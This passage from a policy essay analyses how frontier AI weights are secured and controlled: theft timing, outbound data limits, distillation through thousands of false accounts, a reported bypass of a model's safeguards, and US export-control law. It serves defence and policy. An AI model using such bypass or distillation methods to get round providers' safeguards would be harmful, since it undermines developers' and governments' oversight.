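| 1 | Amateurs | Keep the weights inside the organisation and log access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Monitor copies across the network and gather them on a few controlled systems |
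| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Limit outgoing data in hardware |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Keep the weights on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also warns that an attacker needs only one poorly protected copy, however well the laboratory guards the rest.

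Companies have since put some of these measures into practice. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls are meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. According to ASIS International, the European Union's voluntary code of practice calls for a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, and for regular inspections of those sites. Because the company keeps the registry itself, it is closer to a nuclear plant's own records than to an IAEA inspection.

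Some of the buildings on such a list may belong to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. It infers this partly from the regions where Amazon offers Claude, so it doesn't establish how many copies there are or how well each site protects them. But a laboratory that serves customers through other companies' clouds has to rely on those companies' security.

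RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for reaching it by 2028 or 2029. It prepares for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still counts protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

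### Why a perfect list can miss a theft

Suppose a laboratory starts the month with 12 authorised copies of a model, makes 3 more and deletes 2. Inspectors find 13 files with the right hashes, all in the right places, so the balance is

(12 + 3 − 2) − 13 = 0.

If an intruder had copied one of the files to a server abroad during the month, the inspectors would still find 13, because copying leaves the laboratory's stock unchanged and they don't count files held elsewhere. Stealing plutonium leaves the plant with less of it, and the balance measures that shortfall.

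RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. It concludes that at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly. After the leaks, an inventory at either company could have found every authorised copy still in place.

Counting is still worthwhile because it can reveal extra copies. If inspectors found 14 files where the records allowed for 13, somebody would have made an unauthorised copy, perhaps planning to take it out. A small apparent gain in a plutonium plant is usually a measurement error, but files can be counted exactly, so an extra one would need an explanation. Inspectors would have to search the whole network, though, because a list of known copies wouldn't show where an unrecorded one was stored.

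Logs and alarms are also harder to follow up than broken seals. When a seal on a container of plutonium breaks, inspectors can measure what is inside. If a laboratory's logs show an unexplained one-terabyte transfer, inspectors can't tell whether it contained the weights by counting the remaining copies. Deleting a file also doesn't prove that nobody copied it beforehand.

The theft itself can be very quick. Kimi K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes, so over a connection of 10 gigabits a second it takes

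1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 1,250 seconds,

or about 21 minutes. A monthly check makes some sense for material that takes weeks to turn into bomb parts. Someone with K3's weights could have them running on rented chips the same day, and could by then have sent copies to many other people. The laboratory therefore has to notice the transfer while it is happening, or make it much slower.

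### Limiting the data that leaves

A model's weights take up far more space than the text it writes for most users, so a laboratory can limit outgoing data enough to slow a theft without blocking the model's answers. At 1 megabit a second, copying K3's weights out would take 144 days. A thief who first compressed them to the smallest size Unsloth offers would still need 55 days.

In 2025 Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and meant to slow a theft enough for its security staff to spot the unusual traffic and block it. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the intruder, and want laboratories to test it by trying to get data out. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

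A connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. That is plenty for a research team, but a popular public service might produce 10 million tokens a second. A connection fast enough to carry that much text could also carry K3's file out in about 11 hours. If the company split the service evenly between 100 sites and limited each one separately, stealing the file from one site would take 45 days, but the company would have 100 sites to protect. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

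Nuclear inspectors can leave fuel under seal inside a working reactor, sometimes for 18 months, until the operator next opens the core. The nearest equivalent for a model is a chip that decrypts the weights only inside itself, so someone who takes over the surrounding server can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of this. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks.

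### A loss that moves no file

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without the weights leaving the laboratory. A competitor sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Checking the laboratory's list of copies wouldn't reveal this, because the list stays correct, and the answers go out over the same connection as other users' answers. A nuclear power station has no equivalent problem, because its customers can't recover plutonium from the electricity it sells.

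In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He also said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

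After the United States threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement. The second claim is plausible, since developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but it doesn't help settle whether Moonshot used Fable. Similar answers from the two models would be weak evidence, because training on AI-written text from the web can also give one model another's habits. The provider's records of each account's prompts would be much better evidence if it could link the accounts to Moonshot.

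In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in an earlier campaign, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which could pass for ordinary use. RAND's third level includes a cap on how many requests one account can make, but a company with thousands of accounts can stay below it. Anthropic was arguing for chip controls when it gave these figures. They also predate K3, so they don't show how Moonshot trained it.

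If each of those answers was 1,000 tokens long, all 16 million would come to about 64 gigabytes, or 4 per cent of the size of K3's file. Training a model with 104 billion active weights once on all of them would take about 10²² operations, a thousandth of a 10²⁵-operation training run. The competitor would still need a good model to start from, whereas a stolen weights file would give it the whole model. In the July post for Anthropic, Amodei writes that distillation does not give Chinese developers models equal to the best American ones.

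Training methods can also leak without anyone copying the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 security levels to this kind of knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation, so no inventory could cover it.

### What anyone can count after release

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. Governments could still try to measure how widely people use the model, starting with downloads from sites such as Hugging Face, though download counts are a poor measure of the number of users. In Hyperstack's set-up, four servers each downloaded K3's file to run a single copy of the model. A company could also download the file once and copy it to a thousand servers, or pass it on through a site that publishes no download figures.

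Governments could also look for websites that offer the weights. Hashes would identify exact copies, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash. Investigators would then have to compare the weights directly, or rely on the publisher to name the original model. Governments could find the best-known sites this way and ask them to remove a dangerous model. Removing it would make the model harder for casual users to find, but wouldn't affect copies that people already had.

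Large commercial services are easier to find because they need customers and usually advertise the models they run. A government could require them to report how much they use a particular model, but it would learn little about private use because, as Gomes notes, programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud provider monitors their use.

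The number of chips a country has limits how many copies of a model it can run at once. Eight B300s can hold one uncompressed copy of K3, so a country with 8,000 B300s could run at most 1,000 such copies at once on those chips. Inspectors who knew the chip count could estimate the largest service the country could offer, but not how many people had the weights stored on a drive.

### Which safeguards carry over

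Item lists, seals and surveillance are useful mainly for keeping private weights secure. They can make theft harder and expose careless copying inside a laboratory. An outside inspector could confirm that the laboratory follows its own rules, but could not conclude from a correct list that nobody else has the model.

The material balance works much better for chips. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 500, inspectors should find 11,500. If they find 11,460, 40 are missing, and the data centre can no longer use them. However, chips have no natural significant quantity. Forty B300s could run five copies of K3 but would contribute almost nothing to a frontier training run, so governments would have to decide which use they wanted to prevent.

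Dishonest chip owners could use some of the concealment methods on the IAEA's list. A state might replace missing fuel assemblies with dummies, or bring in material from another plant for the day of the inspection. A chip owner could similarly replace missing chips with broken or borrowed ones. Inspectors could respond by visiting several sites at once and checking each chip's identity using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Thiergart and colleagues already want such keys in chips that handle protected weights.

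Inspectors would have more trouble with undeclared chips. Baker finds that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious places, and the strengthened system has had no known major failure, though it still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if engineers can develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' data.

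Inspectors can also look for secret nuclear work by wiping surfaces with a clean cloth and analysing particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which can show what kind of nuclear material people once handled there. This technique has no counterpart for weights, because a copied model leaves no particles. Logs on the computer that ran it might provide evidence, but the owner can erase them or destroy the drive.

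## Whether export law can reach released weights

Nobody can list every copy of a public model, but a government could still make it illegal to send a copy abroad. The United States would probably do this through the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. These rules also include the chip controls.

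The regulations' reach depends on who has the model and when the government acts. An American developer may be about to publish the weights or may have already published them, a foreign developer may have published them, or a company may keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet without getting the file. The government has the most power over a company that still holds its weights privately and almost none over weights that are already public.

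### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the regulations sets the main limit. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Putting it in a public library or on an open website is enough. Published material falls outside the regulations, so an American can send it to China without a licence, even if it needed one before publication.

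There is no point in restricting information that anyone can already read, and American law also protects the exchange of ideas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion for published information to the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Most open-weight models on Hugging Face probably qualify, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) points out that this depends on each model's licence. A model whose licence forbids downloaders to share the weights would not qualify. The answer is less clear if the licence allows sharing but forbids certain uses, as Meta's does with military use, because it limits what people do with the weights and not who can have them.

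The Commerce Department can also make exceptions that keep published material under control. Some published encryption software stays controlled unless its publisher notifies the government. Since 2020, computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun have also stayed controlled after being posted online, and notifying the government does not lift that control. The department has made no such exception for model weights.

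### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The diffusion rule, which would have set national quotas for chips, also created 4E091, the first American export category for model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and partners and refused the rest. Companies headquartered in those countries or the United States would often have been exempt if they met certain security conditions. The bureau wanted to be strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might keep the model's full abilities permanently and could pass on copies.

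The rule also covered the weights of closed models that companies abroad trained above the threshold on chips made with American technology. The United States makes a similar claim in nuclear trade, where its agreements usually give it a say over the reprocessing of fuel from reactors it supplied.

Published weights were exempt, however much computation had gone into them. A company that privately improved a published model kept the exemption if it added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. Suppose the best published model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and matching it would take the same number. A company could then add up to 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations to that model. If it added 1.5 × 10²⁵, the total would pass 10²⁶ but the new weights would still be exempt. If it added 4 × 10²⁵ and kept the new weights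 private, it would need a licence to export them.

The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because the bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was freely available. In effect, the threshold for a closed model was 10²⁶ operations or the amount needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If somebody published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence.

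That reasoning is sound, but it would have let any foreign developer loosen American controls by publishing a strong enough model. Such releases could raise the threshold, but nothing could lower it below 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would also have missed the frontier Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer.

### Why the government exempted open weights

In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computation and partly because the leading companies kept their better methods secret. It also valued open models because small research groups used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies had built many of the leading translation programs with them, and governments and independent researchers could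 examine them for risks.

The bureau concluded that, for the time being, these benefits outweighed the risks. It promised to keep watching and to consider action if the risks grew.

The argument about weakness was much less convincing by the time Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The benefits remain, and the bureau's point about foreign supply has become stronger. The bureau expected other countries to keep providing increasingly powerful models, which would make controls on American models behind the frontier ineffective. An American licence requirement today would not affect K3 and would mainly restrict its American competitors.

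The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. Harvard Law Review calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the government never made anyone comply with 4E091.

In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distillation.

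### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

Ten months later the same administration used export controls against a closed model. At the start of June 2026 it had issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies before they released advanced models. Anthropic gave officials an early look at its next model and worked with them on the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

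At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whereas the abandoned 2025 rule had mostly exempted the foreign staff of American companies. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

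The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious, describing the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Anthropic had good reason to play down the problem, but the government gave it only verbal evidence and no specific explanation in the letter.

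On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back gradually and could offer Mythos 5 to American organisations, but wider access was still to be agreed.

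*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have lifted the order because it got what it wanted.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China. It had never before used one to cut off every foreign national.

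One of the two legal grounds in the letter is a poor fit for a ban that broad. It allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A model that finds software flaws could plausibly help those services, but that doesn't explain a ban that also covers a Canadian accountant. The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

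Both grounds require an export, and it isn't clear that there was one. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code, which stay on the server. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Its old advice that renting computing power isn't an export also covered the remote use of software. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked that power.

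The government's best reply is probably that foreign competitors can use their access for distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an ordinary chat one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be automated on a huge scale, and a company that sends millions of questions from false accounts is doing something quite different from a customer who wants help with a letter. That difference would support a rule against mass querying, but not one against every foreign user.

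The department could also try to control particular answers. Just Security has argued that AI output can already fall under export controls if it contains controlled technical information, such as how to make a restricted weapon part. The two responsible agencies, in the Commerce and State Departments, had given companies no authoritative guidance on this. Controlling answers would fit existing law better because the user does receive the information. But the June letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

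On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult to bring because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving a judge much less reason to settle the question. When the bureau restricted chip rental in November, it did so by licensing hardware shipments, which avoided the need to claim that remote access is an export.

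In practice, the government can therefore restrict a hosted model very quickly, because the company controls every request and is unlikely to risk prosecution while the restriction's legality is disputed. The government's legal power to exclude all foreigners is doubtful. An order to exclude Chinese or Russian military intelligence would have a stronger legal basis, but it would still depend on treating access as an export.

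### Stopping a first release

If Anthropic had been about to publish Fable 5's weights, the government would have had a stronger claim that an export was taking place, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the technology itself. While the weights were still private, the department could have sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner received them. Foreigners can use a public website, so the letter would have blocked publication for Americans too.

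Anthropic could have replied that section 734.7 permits posting a file on a public website. The government would have answered that the weights weren't published until the upload finished, so the upload was an export of controlled technology. No court has decided this question for model weights. The exception for gun files favours the developer, because the department would have had little need to write it if it could already stop people from posting controlled files. To be reasonably sure of stopping a release, the department would have to write a similar exception for weights. It could do so by changing its own regulations, without a new law from Congress.

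For now, the government relies mostly on voluntary requests, though HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the pre-release reviews are after what happened to Anthropic. On the day the department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the reviews, although the administration has refused to release details of how the reviews work. If the report is right, the exemption is misplaced, because officials can still have a closed model withdrawn after a problem comes to light, as they did with Fable, but they can't withdraw weights that have been released.

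A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest nuclear precedent is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, the law that had made the Nth Country team's work secret as soon as they wrote it down.

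Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom to publish. Several months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

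A government lawyer could argue that the case for restraint is stronger for weights than for Morland's article. Readers of the article would still have had to do nearly all the work of making a bomb, but a downloaded model needs only chips to run. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a judge might well weigh the harm of wrongly blocking publication against the harm of wrongly allowing it, as Warren did.

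The precedent is weak, though. Warren was a trial judge issuing a temporary order, and the case ended before an appeals court ruled on it. He could also rely on a statute written specifically for nuclear weapons information, and Congress has passed nothing like it for AI models. In the end, one other publisher was enough to make the ban useless. Someone who had stolen the weights, or a foreign developer with an equally capable model, could do the same to an order against an American AI company.

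### Encryption code and model weights

The encryption cases of the 1990s are closer to AI in their subject. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. They objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and offered no adequate review by a court. But the full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, and the government relaxed the rules before the court issued a new decision.

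Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that because code makes computers do things, the government may regulate it for reasons unrelated to the ideas in it, if the government's interest is important enough and the rule isn't broader than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the regulations had since changed.

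Neither ruling settles whether weights are speech. A programmer can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody reads Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers for the ideas in them, and no person wrote them one by one. In this respect weights are more like object code, which the Bernstein panel deliberately left out of its decision. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a developer who publishes them is sharing research results. A court might protect publication for those reasons and still let the government restrict the most dangerous models because of what they do.

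In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Based on the Bernstein panel's complaints, these might include requiring the government to publish the abilities that trigger a refusal, decide by a fixed date, and promptly defend any refusal before a judge. The letter that stopped Fable would do badly by these standards because it was confidential and gave no specific reasons.

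At present, no American export rule clearly stops a developer from publishing its weights. The government could probably write one that would survive in court if it covered only models shown to have a very dangerous ability. A requirement to license every large model before publication would be much harder to defend.

### After the weights are public

Export law can do very little about a model that is already public. Section 734.7 exempts it from the regulations, and removing that exemption later wouldn't bring back the copies already made. A new exception to the exemption could bar an American company from sending the file abroad again, but a user in Brazil could still download it from a server in Singapore.

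Export law also does not stop Americans from misusing a model at home, as a Just Security article against controls on open models points out. The article adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access. That would be a serious loss if the model were harmless, but it would be the purpose of controlling a model that could help to start a pandemic.

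Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Existing regulations offer several that don't depend on recalling weights already released. The most obvious are chips and the large clusters that foreign companies rent. Others are weights that developers have not yet published and improved versions that companies keep private.

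The regulations also generally require Americans to get a licence before providing services that they know will support military intelligence in China or Russia, even if the work involves no controlled item. An American engineer who helped a Chinese intelligence agency to fine-tune K3 could therefore break the law, although the agency can download K3 freely. The rule restricts skilled help, which matters most for expensive further training like Cursor's, and does not affect someone who only wants to run the model.

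### Weights published in another country

Export controls apply to what leaves the country, so they don't cover an American downloading K3. The exclusion for published weights also applies equally to foreign and American developers. Even the abandoned rule on 4E091 would have covered only closed foreign models, so a Chinese company could have escaped it by publishing its weights. American officials would have struggled to enforce the rule inside China anyway, but it would have had the strange effect of giving a developer a reason to release its most powerful model.

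After K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on its developers were "on the table", according to Lawfare, which also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Neither measure would remove the model from circulation.

The Commerce Department could put a developer on its Entity List, and suppliers would then need a licence to send it goods or technology covered by the American regulations. This would hurt a company that still depends on American chips or software, but it would do less harm to a Chinese company already affected by the chip controls. Americans could still download a listed developer's published models, because the list restricts what people send to the company.

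Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do any business with the developer. Americans could then no longer pay Moonshot to use K3 on its servers, and an American cloud company could not share its income with Moonshot. A free download is harder to ban. The main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", a category Congress created for works such as books and films, and nobody knows whether model weights belong in it. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit raised a version of the exemption argument about Fable and its answers.

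The most suitable law for foreign models is probably a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department block Americans from using information technology supplied by foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor fit for Fable, but it was designed for imports, so it suits K3 better than an American model. In 2024 the department used it to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The software needed continuing updates from Kaspersky, so the ban soon made it useless. K3 needs no updates from Moonshot, so it would work just as well after all contact ended.

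American law could thus keep K3 out of many products and off the large American cloud services, but this would not be export control and would not reach private copies. It would mostly burden the law-abiding companies that Amodei considers unlikely attackers.

### European and Chinese export law

The European Union has a similar gap. Its Dual-Use Regulation lists the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and member states issue the licences. The controls generally don't apply to software or technology in the public domain, which the regulation defines in nearly the same way as the American rules define published material. According to CEPA's *Curbing Code*, the European Commission was completing a risk assessment during the Biden administration to decide whether AI needed export controls. The EU can act more directly through its AI Act, under which the Commission may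 ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine developers that refuse.

Chinese law may matter more, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and the government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export without permission. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to that catalogue. China could try to add the weights of advanced models too, and a company like Moonshot would have no equivalent of Bernstein's case to rely on.

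So far China's government has chosen to encourage publication, but with reservations. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into the line about open source. China's regulation on generative AI likewise gives equal weight to development and security, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model that is dangerous to release, the government's decision on that balance will matter far more than section 734.7.

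## How long a released model keeps its strategic value

Nobody can withdraw a model once it is public. Newer models soon overtake it, but it can often still do harm. A released model's strategic half-life is the time it takes to lose half of a stated advantage. That may be about two months or about five months, depending on the advantage, and some advantages may never fall by half.

### Rank, harm and replacement cost

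A model's rank among the best models of the day falls whenever somebody releases a better one. The harm a model can do depends on what it helps people do and how well others have prepared for that. A model's replacement cost is what another developer would have to spend to train an equally good one.

In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. By December, OpenAI's newest models were breaking into a much harder network, so K3 had fallen further behind the frontier, but a copy downloaded in July could still attack the first network just as well.

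People may get more out of the same weights as they learn to use them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the developer's prompt for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Better tools, more computation per attempt or some fine-tuning can make a larger difference, so the first tests of a released model give only a lower bound on what it can do.

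Enriched uranium hardly changes with age either. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, so 25 kilograms of it would lose around 25 milligrams in a thousand years. A bomb's explosives and electronics age much faster, but its owner can replace them and reuse the uranium. An old bomb can still destroy a city after a rival has built a better one. Weights last as well as uranium, but defenders have more ways to make an old model less useful to an attacker.

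The cost of replacing a model matters most when a government is deciding whether to keep it private. If another developer could train an equally capable model for a few million dollars, withholding the weights would protect people only from those who lack the money or skill to do so.

Developers can make bad decisions if they judge a model's harm by comparing it with existing models. OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it in 2025, and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach a moving target. If developers released ten models in a row, each 20 per cent more dangerous than the last, no single release would seem to add much, but the tenth would be about six times as dangerous as the model they started from.

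### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI ranks models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

That result depends on a generous definition of catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times with randomly resampled results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model did better in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These are central estimates, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap so much that Epoch's test could treat the two models as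 equal. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average gap grew to six months.

CAISI compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. It treats models like students taking an exam and estimates each model's ability, *θ*, together with each question's difficulty, *δ*. The chance that a model answers correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

In May 2026, CAISI reported results for DeepSeek V4 Pro from nine tests in cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored about 800 on CAISI's published scale, compared with about 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task about 7 per cent of the time if GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving it.

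These scores also give a rough estimate of how quickly a model falls behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and had around 13 times the odds of solving any given task. At that rate, the odds for a model that stayed at GPT-5's level would have halved about every 2.3 months relative to those of OpenAI's newest model. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it compares only two models.

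AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with earlier closed ones on cyber security alone, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate based on a cyber version of its index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model. The table gives these estimates and the average that Epoch AI published in 2025.

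| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
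| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

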